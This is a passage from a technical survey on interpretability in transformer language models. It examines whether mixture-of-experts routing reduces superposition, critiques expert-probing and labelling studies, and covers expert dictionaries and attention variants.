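| Eight active neurons per MLP (Korznikov and colleagues) | 5 layers, residual width 256 | MLPs 8 times wider | Validation loss, data and training steps |
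| Concept layer (Madsen and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters | Within about 10% of the average benchmark score | Approximate parameter count, but not compute or data |
| Restricted head mixing (Kerce and Fox) | About 23 to 29 million parameters | 2.5% to 8% higher loss | Data, training length and the two-stream design |
| Two streams instead of one (Kerce and Fox) | About 23 to 29 million parameters | About 3% higher loss | Data, training length and head mixing |

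The table can't be used to rank the designs, because some studies measured the extra resources needed for equal performance and others measured the performance lost. SoLU appears to sacrifice much less performance or efficiency than any of these, but it left spread-out features in place. The Sparse Transformer's eightfold width requires more memory and more computation, since the model must calculate all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight.

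The scale at which these designs were tested matters as much as their performance penalty. Kerce and Fox trained on grade-school teaching material and warn that the penalty could grow on more varied text. The models trained on stories and Python code are similarly narrow. Only the concept layer has a result at the scale of a practical language model, and almost all of the network before that layer remains as hard to interpret as an ordinary transformer.

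## Whether mixture-of-experts routing reduces superposition

Sparse weights require too much computation for large models, but developers use another form of sparsity that reduces computation. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the MLP with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Several studies suggest that this also makes neurons less polysemantic. The evidence is stronger for neurons inside the experts than for the layer's output, which may become harder to interpret.

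### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer has N experts, E₁ to E_N, and a router. The router, usually a single matrix, gives each expert a score for the current token. The layer keeps the highest few scores, converts them into weights g that typically sum to one, and sets all other weights to zero. With x for the token's vector, the output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs the two with the highest router scores for each token. For one token, the scores are 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, so experts 1 and 3 run. A softmax over their two scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs (2, 0, 1) and expert 3 outputs (0, 4, −1), the weighted sum is (1.46, 1.08, 0.46), which the layer adds to the residual stream. The third coordinate includes output from both experts.

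Routing sparsity is the fraction of experts that run on each token, and a lower fraction means sparser routing. The open model OLMoE-1B-7B runs 8 of 64 experts, each with 1,024 neurons, so a token uses 8,192 of the layer's 65,536 neurons. *OLMoE* (2024) compared an MoE of this shape with a dense model that had 8,192 neurons per layer. Both used 1.3 billion parameters per token, but the MoE had 6.9 billion in total. The MoE matched the dense model's final performance with about a third of the training tokens. Because it processed 37% fewer tokens per second, this took about half the dense model's training time.

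An MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which whole blocks of neurons are zero on each token. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, derive this by placing the experts' neurons side by side and multiplying each neuron's activation by its expert's routing weight. An ordinary MoE therefore switches neurons on and off in groups, whereas the Sparse Transformer described earlier picks its eight active neurons individually.

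### Why routing might reduce superposition

In a dense layer, every neuron runs on every token, so a neuron reserved for a rare feature wastes computation on almost all of them. Sharing the neuron among several rare features reduces this waste. An MoE layer can leave an expert idle until its features occur, so a reserved neuron takes up memory but little computation. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) argues that this removes much of the incentive for superposition.

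Routing also reduces the number of feature pairs that can interfere. A layer with 100 features has 4,950 pairs that might overlap. If a router divides the features evenly among four experts, only 1,200 pairs share an expert.

Features also become more frequent within an expert. Suppose that 1% of all tokens contain a feature, and the router sends all of those tokens to an expert that handles one token in 16. The feature is then active on 16% of that expert's tokens. In the two-feature example from the first section, where each feature was active 1% of the time, sharing a dimension gave an error 50 times smaller than dropping a feature. At 16%, the error is only about three times smaller, so superposition has a much smaller advantage.

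The main counterargument is that all experts read from and write to the same residual stream. Adding experts gives the model more neurons to compute features with, but it doesn't widen the stream. An expert may therefore give each feature its own neuron and still have to write those features along overlapping directions.

### A toy model with experts

Chaudhari and colleagues extended the toy model of superposition from the first section by replacing its single network with a learned router and several small networks, called experts. In a small comparison with 20 features, a dense model with six dimensions represented ten of them, while an MoE with three two-dimensional experts represented eight. Unlike in the dense model, features in the MoE could interfere only if they shared an expert.

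To measure superposition, Chaudhari and colleagues counted features per dimension. A fully represented feature has a weight vector of length about 1, so the sum of an expert's squared weights roughly counts its features. With m dimensions per expert and A experts active at once, their measure is

(1/A) × sum over experts of p × (sum of squared weights) ÷ m

where p reflects how much the model uses the expert. A value above one indicates superposition. They tested 100 features on a dense model with 20 dimensions and on MoEs that divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts rose.

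These MoEs ran between 20% and 25% of their experts, so the experiment mainly varied the number of experts, not the routing sparsity. The measure is also ambiguous because the paper defines p both as the probability that an expert runs, which sums over the experts to A, the number running at a time, and as the expert's average routing weight, which sums to one. If the researchers used the routing weight, dividing by A lowers the scores of the 10- and 20-expert models for a reason unrelated to superposition. The comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model is unaffected, because only one expert ran at a time.

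The dense model also reconstructed its input more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Some of the reduction in superposition therefore came from the mixture-of-experts models storing fewer features.

In dense toy models, small changes in a feature's sparsity or importance can abruptly change how the model stores it. The model may ignore the feature at one setting, then give it its own dimension or store it in superposition at the next. Chaudhari and colleagues looked for these phase changes in models with two or three features and one active expert. They found abrupt changes in the dense models but mostly gradual ones in the MoEs. At intermediate sparsity, neighbouring settings gave a mixture of outcomes, which may partly reflect unstable training. They conclude that treating an MoE as a collection of small dense models is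 misleading, since the router changes which inputs each expert learns from.

Routing did not eliminate superposition. The researchers trained 100 models, each with ten ten-dimensional experts, on 100 features. With ordinary random initialization, 46% of the experts represented no features without interference, and 39% represented only one without it. A mixture-of-experts model could in theory avoid superposition by having a separate expert for every combination of features that occur together. With 100 features and five active at a time, this would take about 75 million experts.

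The toy model has no shared stream, so it can't test the counterargument about one. The router receives the features already separated, and each expert's reconstruction has one output coordinate per feature. Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that a feature has little interference, not that it lines up with a neuron. They list the missing attention layers, the independent artificial features and the reconstruction task among the reasons their results might not carry over to language models.

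### Probing the neurons inside experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested twelve trained language models, six dense and six MoE. They used k-sparse probing on 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX fractions, function definitions in code and words in capitals. They trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons in every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoEs. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples, but probed each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it. They reported the best F1 score for each concept. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive examples found.

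The MoEs did better in all four categories of concept. The difference was largest with a single neuron, where the best experts often scored close to the maximum and dense layers did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model with about as many total parameters but seven times as many active per token. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that sparse routing, not capacity, explains most of the difference.

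Models with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of 8 experts (25%), scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 (about 6%). But these models come from different companies and differ in much more than routing. Mixtral's experts have 14,336 neurons each and Qwen's have 768, so expert size could also matter.

### How much the test favours experts

An expert's neurons run only on tokens routed to that expert, so testing them only on those tokens matches how they operate. But the router has already done some of the classification. If 90% of the test tokens reaching an expert are positive examples, a probe that ignores the neurons and labels every token positive scores an F1 of 0.95. On the balanced tokens used for a dense layer, the same probe scores 0.67. Choosing the best expert for each concept therefore favours experts that receive mostly positive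 examples.

The search also covered many more candidates in the MoEs. The table shows how many layers or experts were compared to find the best one for each concept, and how many tokens each would receive if routing were even.

| Model | Experts active | Candidates searched | Tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 32 | 5,000 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 | 1,250 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | 625 |
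| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 | about 313 |

Herbst and colleagues reserved a quarter of the tokens for testing. They describe no separate validation set for choosing among candidates, so they presumably chose by test score, which favors candidates that scored well by chance. If every candidate's true accuracy were 85%, the best of 32 dense layers would score about 87% by chance, and the best of 1,024 OLMoE experts, each tested on about 156 tokens, would score about 94%. The actual inflation could be smaller, because candidates are neither equally good nor independent. Still, models with sparser routing have more candidates and fewer test tokens for each, so selection could produce the reported trend even if routing sparsity had no effect on the neurons.

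The OLMo comparison shows that the MoE's advantage doesn't depend on having more parameters in total, but it doesn't correct for the token filtering or the wider search. OLMoE divides its parameters among about 1.05 million MLP neurons, three times as many as OLMo-7B, so there are more chances to find a good one. The dense and MoE models that *OLMoE* trained with matching settings would make a cleaner comparison, although their total sizes differ. A fairer probe would test every token, count an expert's neurons as zero when the expert doesn't run, and choose the best neuron on separate data.

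Yang and colleagues came closer to this in models trained on chess games. They analyzed the MoE as one wide MLP, so neurons in unused experts counted as zero. A standard MoE with 2 of 8 experts active scored 0.424 for coverage of board properties and 0.734 for board reconstruction, compared with 0.356 and 0.608 for a dense model with the same number of active parameters. However, the MoE had four times as many neurons. Coverage also rose when they widened dense models, so width may explain much of the gain. The MoE still provides that width with less computation than an equally wide dense model.

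*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an MoE with a dense model using a crosscoder, an SAE variant that learns one dictionary for two models and identifies features specific to either. It found far fewer features specific to the MoE than to the dense model. The MoE-specific features were active more often than the shared ones, and the dense-specific features less often. Frequently active features don't look like the narrow concepts one might expect from specialized experts. But the researchers had not checked what the features meant, and they concluded that crosscoders need substantial changes to compare such different models well.

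### Experts that write to separate coordinates

In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined the layer's output instead of the neurons inside it. Each expert in their design reads the whole residual stream but writes only to its own part of the output. Their language models have 768 residual stream coordinates and 768 experts per layer, so each expert writes to one coordinate. Each expert has eight neurons. Only 38 experts run on each token, so the other 730 coordinates receive nothing from that layer.

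The first experiment used an artificial task with 32 hidden causes. The model received one noisy pattern produced by a cause and had to predict another. Dense, standard MoE and Wide Experts models predicted about equally well. Both routed models chose experts largely according to the cause, but only Wide Experts kept the causes in mostly separate output coordinates. A standard MoE can therefore have specialized experts whose results are mixed in the output.

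The team then trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens of science text and code. They scored readability with automated descriptions, using 20 passages that strongly activated a coordinate to write each description and another 20 to test it. Some descriptions are vague enough to fit almost anything, so they also rated descriptions borrowed from other coordinates. If r is the score with the correct description and q the score with a borrowed one, then

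specificity = (r − q) ÷ (1 − q)

The standard MoE had a higher raw score (r = 0.630) than the other two models, but its descriptions fitted other coordinates almost as well (q = 0.495). Together, these values give 0.27.

| Layer | Total parameters | Loss | Specificity | Specificity after random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 363.7 million | 2.22 | 0.268 | 0.289 |
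| Wide Experts | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.384 |

Rotating the output made no difference to the dense model and little to the standard MoE, as expected from the rotation argument for the residual stream. Wide Experts lost much of its advantage when its output was rotated, so its original coordinates are special. This is because the architecture keeps each coordinate at zero unless the router selects its expert, and rotation fills in the zeros. An SAE trained on the dense model's output scored 0.489, close to the score for Wide Experts without an SAE.

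With separate coordinates, the MoE lost about 85% of its advantage over the dense model. The standard MoE lowered the loss by 0.232 relative to the dense model, while Wide Experts lowered it by only 0.035. The comparison isn't exact, since the standard MoE used 3.3% more computation and a third more parameters than Wide Experts. A developer who chose an MoE for efficiency would have little reason to use separate coordinates.

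Mankash and colleagues also tested whether the labelled coordinates affect predictions. Wide Experts completed "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". Zeroing four coordinates with labels related to numbers and measurement lowered the probability of "degrees" only from 0.715 to 0.670, so most of the support for that prediction came from elsewhere. Adding seven strong values from this prompt to "A rectangle has four" changed the top prediction from "sides" to "degrees". None of 500 matched random sets did this. The team chose these prompts and coordinates by hand, and scored the readability of only one trained model per architecture.

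### Clean neurons and crowded outputs

The probing results and the Wide Experts results are compatible because they concern different parts of the layer. Herbst and colleagues probed neurons inside the experts, where the activation function creates a privileged basis. Mankash and colleagues read the layer's output, where an ordinary model's design does not create one.

In the standard MoE that Mankash and colleagues trained, each layer has 768 experts with eight neurons each, or 6,144 neurons. Each neuron adds to the 768-dimensional residual stream along its own direction. At most 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so many of the neurons' output directions would have to overlap even if every neuron represented exactly one feature. The dense model has only 455 neurons per layer, so their output directions could all be perpendicular. Routing may therefore reduce superposition among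 neurons while increasing it in the output.

Interpreting an output coordinate also requires accounting for every neuron that can write to it. Over many tokens, these include all 6,144 neurons in the standard MoE, 455 in the dense model and eight in Wide Experts. This may be why descriptions of the standard MoE's coordinates were so unspecific. But its experts were far smaller than those Herbst and colleagues probed, which had 768 to 14,336 neurons, so the readability score may not carry over to larger models.

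Even with Wide Experts, separation lasts for only one layer's update. The next layer's experts write to the same 768 coordinates, attention can write to all of them, and the residual stream adds everything together.

### Experts designed to be monosemantic

Two other designs try to make the experts or their neurons monosemantic. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of experts to 262,144 per layer, on the theory that an expert in an ordinary MoE must cover many unrelated concepts. Storing that many experts separately would take too much memory. PEER, an earlier design with single-neuron experts, would need 4.3 billion parameters per layer for a million experts.

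Monet instead builds experts from shared parts. One version stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves and can combine any input half with any output half, which gives 512 × 512 experts. Memory therefore grows with the square root of the number of experts. But the 512 experts that share an input half compute the same hidden activations and differ only in how they map those activations to outputs.

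Park and colleagues trained Monet models of 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The better version of the largest model averaged 0.511 on eight benchmarks with no examples in the prompt, compared with 0.520 for a dense model of 3.8 billion parameters. Monet calculates all the stored halves for each token and assigns most of them a weight of zero, so it saves much less computation than ordinary routing. OLMoE averaged 0.502 after the same number of training tokens, using only about 1.3 billion parameters per token.

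The evidence that Monet's experts are monosemantic comes partly from examples. One expert has the label "Chemical Compounds" and responds strongly to letters in formulas such as SO₂. But some of the passages that activate it most strongly are about products labelled "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", so it may respond to formula-like text more generally.

Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X to make neurons sparse within each expert. It uses ReLU, which sets many activations to exactly zero, and its router favours experts likely to have few active neurons. Counting the active neurons directly would mean running every expert, which would lose the computation that routing saves, so the router estimates the count from the average and spread of each expert's input weights. The table shows their chess results, where all the models had similar prediction losses.

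| Layer | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GeLU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Dense, GeGLU | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
| Standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet scored below the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that its experts can't work independently because they share parts, though the tests used chess rather than the language models Monet was designed for. The low GeGLU score also counts against the idea that gated units make neurons more readable, at least in chess.

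MoE-X covered board properties no better than the standard MoE, but it scored higher on reconstruction. Nearly all of that gain came from ReLU, which raised the reconstruction score to 0.829 without the special router. ReLU had slightly lowered both scores in the dense model, so it seems to help only when combined with routing.

Yang and colleagues trained eight-expert versions of MoE-X on ordinary text, basing them on GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters. The smaller MoE-X had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 19.4 on one text collection, compared with 18.4 for a standard MoE and 22.8 for GPT-2. The comparison with GPT-2 is uneven because both MoEs used 180 million parameters per token, while GPT-2 used 124 million. In a test of automated descriptions, the smaller MoE-X roughly matched an SAE on GPT-2, and the larger one did better.

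Making more units sparse doesn't guarantee that each has a single meaning. *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on models that extend PEER and Monet, describes groups of experts that specialize in areas such as code and biomedical text. The report does not yet show that individual experts are monosemantic, and its models all have fewer than one billion parameters. A commenter pointed out that training can hide extra meanings in combinations of experts. One expert active alone might mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird". Each expert would rarely be active and might seem to have a clear meaning, but describing them one at a time would miss the meaning "bird".

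## What experts and routers do, and how tools adapt to them

Even if each neuron in an expert represents one thing, the expert as a whole may have many jobs. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, which could represent 768 unrelated things. If each expert does have a single job, interpreting the model takes much less work. Its 48 layers have 128 experts each, so 6,144 short descriptions would cover them all, whereas SAEs would produce millions of features to describe. Researchers disagree about whether such descriptions work, partly because they have measured different things.

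### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues automatically labeled every expert in 14 layers of three MoE models. The router may select an expert that outputs almost nothing, so they ranked passages for each expert by the length of the vector it added to the residual stream. A language model read the top 20 passages, along with the tokens whose scores the expert raised most, and wrote a one-sentence label. A second model used the label to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were active. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

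Many of the labels describe narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX formatting blocks, another completes terms from the rules of role-playing games, and a Qwen expert handles Iranian provinces and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad subjects or particular tokens.

They also used the labels to write new test sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on "the" and raise the score of "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target word's score, or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so being selected is nearly enough to put an expert in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the expert didn't run 80% of the time, compared with the 87.5% expected by chance if all experts were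 used equally. The test shows that labels help predict when an expert runs. It is weaker evidence that the expert matters to the model's prediction, because the researchers added up direct contributions and never removed an expert to see whether the prediction changed.

Their other evidence that experts do narrow tasks is a specialization score. They divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the tokens each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the score was highest with 5,000 clusters. But merging clusters can never increase this type of score, so it tends to rise with the number of clusters whatever the experts do.

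### A standing committee

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found much less specialization. Wang, Xu and colleagues grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains and averaged the routing weights in each. They highlight layers from three models in which a "standing committee" of two to five experts ranked near the top in almost every domain. Five of the 128 experts in a middle layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B received 67% of the routing weight, and four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite received 70.5%, the highest share.

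By default, they read the router only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same phrase, such as "Answer:", and the model must then choose a letter. The same experts might therefore run at that position whatever the question's subject. Training usually penalizes uneven use of experts, so it would be surprising if a few of them dominated this much on every token. They also cite supplementary results on web text, where the endings should vary more.

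Suppressing the committee in any one of three representative layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. Guessing would score 25%, so the intervention seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer at all. The team acknowledges that it did not systematically suppress other groups of experts for comparison, and removing any group with that much routing weight might do similar damage.

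Committee experts often handled words such as "the", "in" and "suppose", and the researchers infer that these experts deal with grammar and the framing of reasoning. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt inferences from tokens alone. The tokens with the most routing weight for one Qwen expert were words like "the" and "of", but the SAE features it contributed to were about algorithms and exercise. One of these features was active only at the "<=" symbol in a binary search. A common word's vector also carries information about its context, so an expert that handles "the" may be doing specialized work.

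### Routing and the geometry of the stream

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace specialization to the vectors that the router reads. With h for the normalized residual stream and P for the router's matrix, the scores of two tokens differ by

Ph₁ − Ph₂ = P(h₁ − h₂)

so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. Legal texts may share experts simply because their vectors are similar, and a standing committee may reflect something that all the vectors have in common. Measurements on five models agreed with this.

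Tokens with very different vectors can get identical router scores. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 experts per layer and a residual stream of 2,816 dimensions, so at least 2,688 of those dimensions have no effect on a given router's scores. The paper's plots show dissimilar vectors with similar scores, although its abstract describes similar vectors as both necessary and sufficient for similar routing.

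The resulting patterns can be hard to interpret. The researchers ran competition mathematics solutions written by language models through three MoEs. Two solutions to the same problem written by different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than two solutions to different problems written by the same model.

In the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon activated the same experts, but their routing diverged once the model began answering the question. Removing 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts, but substantially on text that included answers. An audit that recorded routing only on prompts could therefore miss experts that matter during generation.

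Experts could still specialize in tasks. Features are directions in the residual stream, so a router that routes tokens by the stream's geometry can also route them by feature.

### Several jobs in one expert

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) proposes that each expert handles many unrelated fine-grained features. It gives two reasons to expect this. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as they can share a dimension in superposition. Training also rewards spreading tokens evenly across experts, so if a training batch covers few subjects, the model has to spread each subject over many experts.

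For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b and one of OLMoE, the researchers took the 20 SAE latents that best predicted its selection and sorted the latents' descriptions into about 50 topics. A single-topic expert would have all 20 in one topic, and random assignment would spread them over an average of 16.6 topics. The averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Some of their descriptions combine unrelated subjects, such as C preprocessor directives with spices and herbs. The counts depend on how finely the researchers divide the topics, but these averages are hard to reconcile with one coherent domain per expert.

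RouterInterp also turns such latents into a description of when the router selects an expert. It scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.38 and 0.31 for the method of Herbst and colleagues. These scores can't be compared with the original Herbst scores above 0.8, because those came from a test with equal numbers of positive and negative passages, where always answering "active" would score 0.67. RouterInterp used 15 positives in every 100 passages, where always answering "active" would score 0.26.

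The two tests also used different passages. Herbst and colleagues used passages where an expert's output was strongest, while Lasy and colleagues used any passage containing a token routed to the expert. An expert could have one main function when its output is strong and still run on many other tokens where it contributes little. The ratings of SoLU neurons had a similar problem.

Zhuo and colleagues measured contributions instead of selection. They trained SAEs with about a million latents each on the output of three Qwen3-30B-A3B layers. Before its threshold, a latent is a dot product between a direction w and the layer's output, plus a bias b. The output is a weighted sum over experts, so the latent splits exactly:

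latent = g₁(w · E₁(x)) + g₂(w · E₂(x)) + … + b

Suppose two experts run with weights 0.6 and 0.4, their dot products with w are 8 and −2, and the bias is −1. The first expert contributes 4.8 and the second −0.8, so adding the bias gives the latent a value of 3. Zhuo and colleagues counted only positive contributions, because a strong negative contribution switches the latent off and so never appears in the data.

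In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to an active latent supplied 51% of the positive total on average, although the largest routing weight averaged only 23%. Of the sampled latents that one expert mainly drove, 86.7% concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% for the other experts. Others specialized in geometry or front-end web code. But one expert combined algorithms with exercise, so even a short list of themes can mix unrelated subjects.

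| Source | Tokens studied | Property measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Those where the expert writes most strongly | Fit of a one-sentence label | Most labels score above 0.8 |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Last token by default | Routing weight | A few experts dominate across domains |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | Tokens in prompts and answers | Similarity of vectors and routing | Similar vectors reach similar experts |
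| Lasy and colleagues | Any token routed to the expert | Topics of the features that predict selection | About 11 topics among 20 features |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Those where a feature is active | Each expert's share of the feature | Most features have one or two main experts |

The most direct disagreement is between Herbst et al. and Lasy et al. Both tested OLMoE, and one short label can't fully describe an expert that handles a dozen unrelated topics. The other results are largely compatible. A few experts could dominate at the end of every exam question while the rest specialize in Java or geometry elsewhere. The number of experts may also matter. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 per layer and gpt-oss-20b has 32, so each Qwen expert has fewer topics to cover. Researchers could test the main disagreement by sorting an expert's tokens by how strongly it writes, then checking whether the unrelated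 topics occur mainly where it writes weakly.

### Forcing a different route

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) changed the routing directly. They built on a finding by Ye and colleagues that single experts are polysemantic, but the sequence of experts that process a token across layers has a clearer meaning. For example, a colon in a clock time takes a different path from a colon in a Python type annotation.

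Athmaram and colleagues found the path of experts that colons in clock times used most, then raised those experts' router scores while Qwen3-30B-A3B continued from a type annotation. Digits rose from 8.7% to 79.2% of the generated text, compared with 1.8% when a random path was used. Changing the topic worked less well. A path built from Chinese religious words made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but their total probability was still below 1% and the generated text hardly changed.

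In the topic experiments, the boosted experts received about 96% of the routing weight, while the top-ranked expert normally gets about 42%. The religion experts still more than tripled the probability of religious words when given 42%, but had no measurable effect when given an equal one-eighth share. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what these experts can do when they dominate than of their ordinary role.

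Removing a single expert during normal use had no reliable effect, perhaps because the others compensated. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) notes that switching an expert off is a weaker intervention than forcing one on, because the first removes one of many options while the second fills one of the few active places. Finding no effect from removing one expert is therefore poor evidence that the expert is irrelevant.

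### When a patch switches experts

Routing also complicates experiments that are not about routing. Patching an activation or adding a steering vector can change which experts run, and this change can be abrupt even though the router's scores change smoothly.

Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and runs only the one with the higher score. The stream at one position is (1.00, 0.98), and the router uses the first coordinate as A's score and the second as B's. A adds twice the first coordinate to some output, and B subtracts the second coordinate from it. The table shows the effect of patching the second coordinate.

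| Increase in second coordinate | A's score | B's score | Expert that runs | Actual output | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | A | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | A | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.01 | B | −1.01 | 2.00 |

The smaller patch does nothing, and the larger one changes the output by about 3. The gradient is zero at the starting point because expert A's output doesn't depend on the second coordinate and a tiny change doesn't alter the selection. Attribution patching would therefore miss the effect. A researcher who ran the full patch would see it, but might wrongly conclude that the second coordinate directly affects the output.

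When a small patch changes which experts run, the jump in output should usually be smaller in a model that runs eight experts per token than in one that runs fewer. The patch will most easily replace the eighth-ranked expert, whose weight averaged only 0.074 in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Replacing an expert may matter more in gpt-oss-120b, which runs four. Small changes can also accumulate, because routers in later layers take the altered residual stream as input.

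Researchers can isolate the effect of rerouting by running the patch twice, once with free routing and once with the original experts and weights held fixed, and comparing the results. Gradients can still help if researchers compute them for the router's scores instead of the layer's output. In the example, B's score is 0.02 below A's, so a researcher can predict that a patch will switch the expert if it raises B's score by more than 0.02. RouterInterp similarly uses gradients to estimate which features affect expert selection.

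Athmaram and colleagues describe RARE, a steering method by Zhibo Zhang and colleagues that restricts the added vector to directions that have no effect on the router. In any one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, most of the stream's dimensions have no effect on the router, which leaves plenty of room for the vector. But the model's 30 routers have 3,840 rows in total, more than the stream's 2,816 dimensions, so a direction that has no effect on one router could easily affect another.

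### Dictionaries for experts

Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, but anyone interpreting the model has to examine all of them, since the next token may use others. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 3,840 routed experts, gpt-oss-120b has 4,608 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 10,240, based on the configurations in *Routes of Reasoning* (2026). SAEs as large as those of Zhuo and colleagues would have about 50 million latents in total across Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers.

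Training a separate dictionary for each expert leaves each dictionary with only part of the data. If a layer uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, ten million training tokens provide an average of 625,000 per expert. An expert used a tenth as often as average would get 62,500, which may be too few for its dictionary to learn the rarer features.

In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) tested whether separate dictionaries are still worthwhile. They gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. When the router selected an expert, that expert's dictionary could use up to four features, for a maximum of 32 per token. They trained an SAE version, which reconstructs each expert's output, and a transcoder version, which predicts that output from the layer's input.

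They compared this with three controls. Two assigned dictionaries by routing rank, with one dictionary for whichever expert had the highest weight, another for the second highest, and so on. The third kept 128 dictionaries but reshuffled their assignment to experts for every sequence. The scores are the fraction of variance in the experts' weighted outputs that the dictionaries explain.

| Dictionary assignment | Features considered per token | SAE | Transcoder |
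|---|---|---|---|
| By expert | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| By rank, with the same total number of features | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| By rank, with the same number considered per token | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Reshuffled | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Knowing which expert ran clearly helps, but part of the benefit may come from giving each dictionary a smaller space to cover when it is tied to one expert. Each expert has 704 neurons, so its outputs occupy at most 704 of the stream's 2,816 dimensions. The reshuffled transcoder also had an especially hard task, since its dictionaries had no way to determine which expert's output to predict.

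Bistras and Johnson haven't tested whether people can interpret the features or whether the features preserve the model's predictions. They also didn't compare their method with one SAE on the combined output, or with the experts' own neurons, which need no extra training. Nearly half of the variance remained unexplained after a short training run, and the expert-based SAE took 10 to 12% more computing time than the control with the same number of features. The better reconstruction is encouraging, but it was measured in only one layer of one model.

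### Attribution graphs for MoE models

Researchers have built transcoder-based attribution graphs for dense models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) covers Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to Gemma 3 4B. It is unclear whether anyone has built a full set of transcoders, or an attribution graph, for a large MoE model. The transcoders that Bistras and Johnson trained cover one of 30 layers.

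Applying these graphs directly to an MoE could miss features that affect routing. The graphs weight each connection by the network's response to small changes, frozen at its values for one prompt. In an MoE, that response would include only the experts that ran, so the graph could trace their contributions correctly but omit a feature whose only effect was to make the router choose them. The graphs already have a similar gap because they freeze attention patterns. For MoE layers, researchers could add the router's scores to the graph and trace which features raised the selected experts' scores above those of the closest unselected experts.

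## Attention variants that save memory or computation

Developers have changed both attention and the MLP so that models need less memory or computation. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the text. The Meta model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) has 52 layers with 32 query heads each, and every query has 128 entries. If each head had its own keys and values, stored at two bytes per number, the cache for 100,000 tokens would take up about 85 gigabytes. The actual cache takes up about 1.4 gigabytes, because heads share keys and values and three-quarters of the layers attend to only the last 2,048 tokens.

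These changes don't alter the form of the residual stream or the MLPs, so researchers can still train probes, SAEs and transcoders there. They have more effect on tools that treat an attention head as a unit.

### What a standard head reveals

In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own query, key, value and output matrices. The layer sums the heads' outputs, so a researcher can remove one head without changing what the others in that layer contribute.

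The four matrices affect the result only through two products. With x_i for the normalized stream at the current position and x_j for the stream at an earlier one,

score from i to j = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

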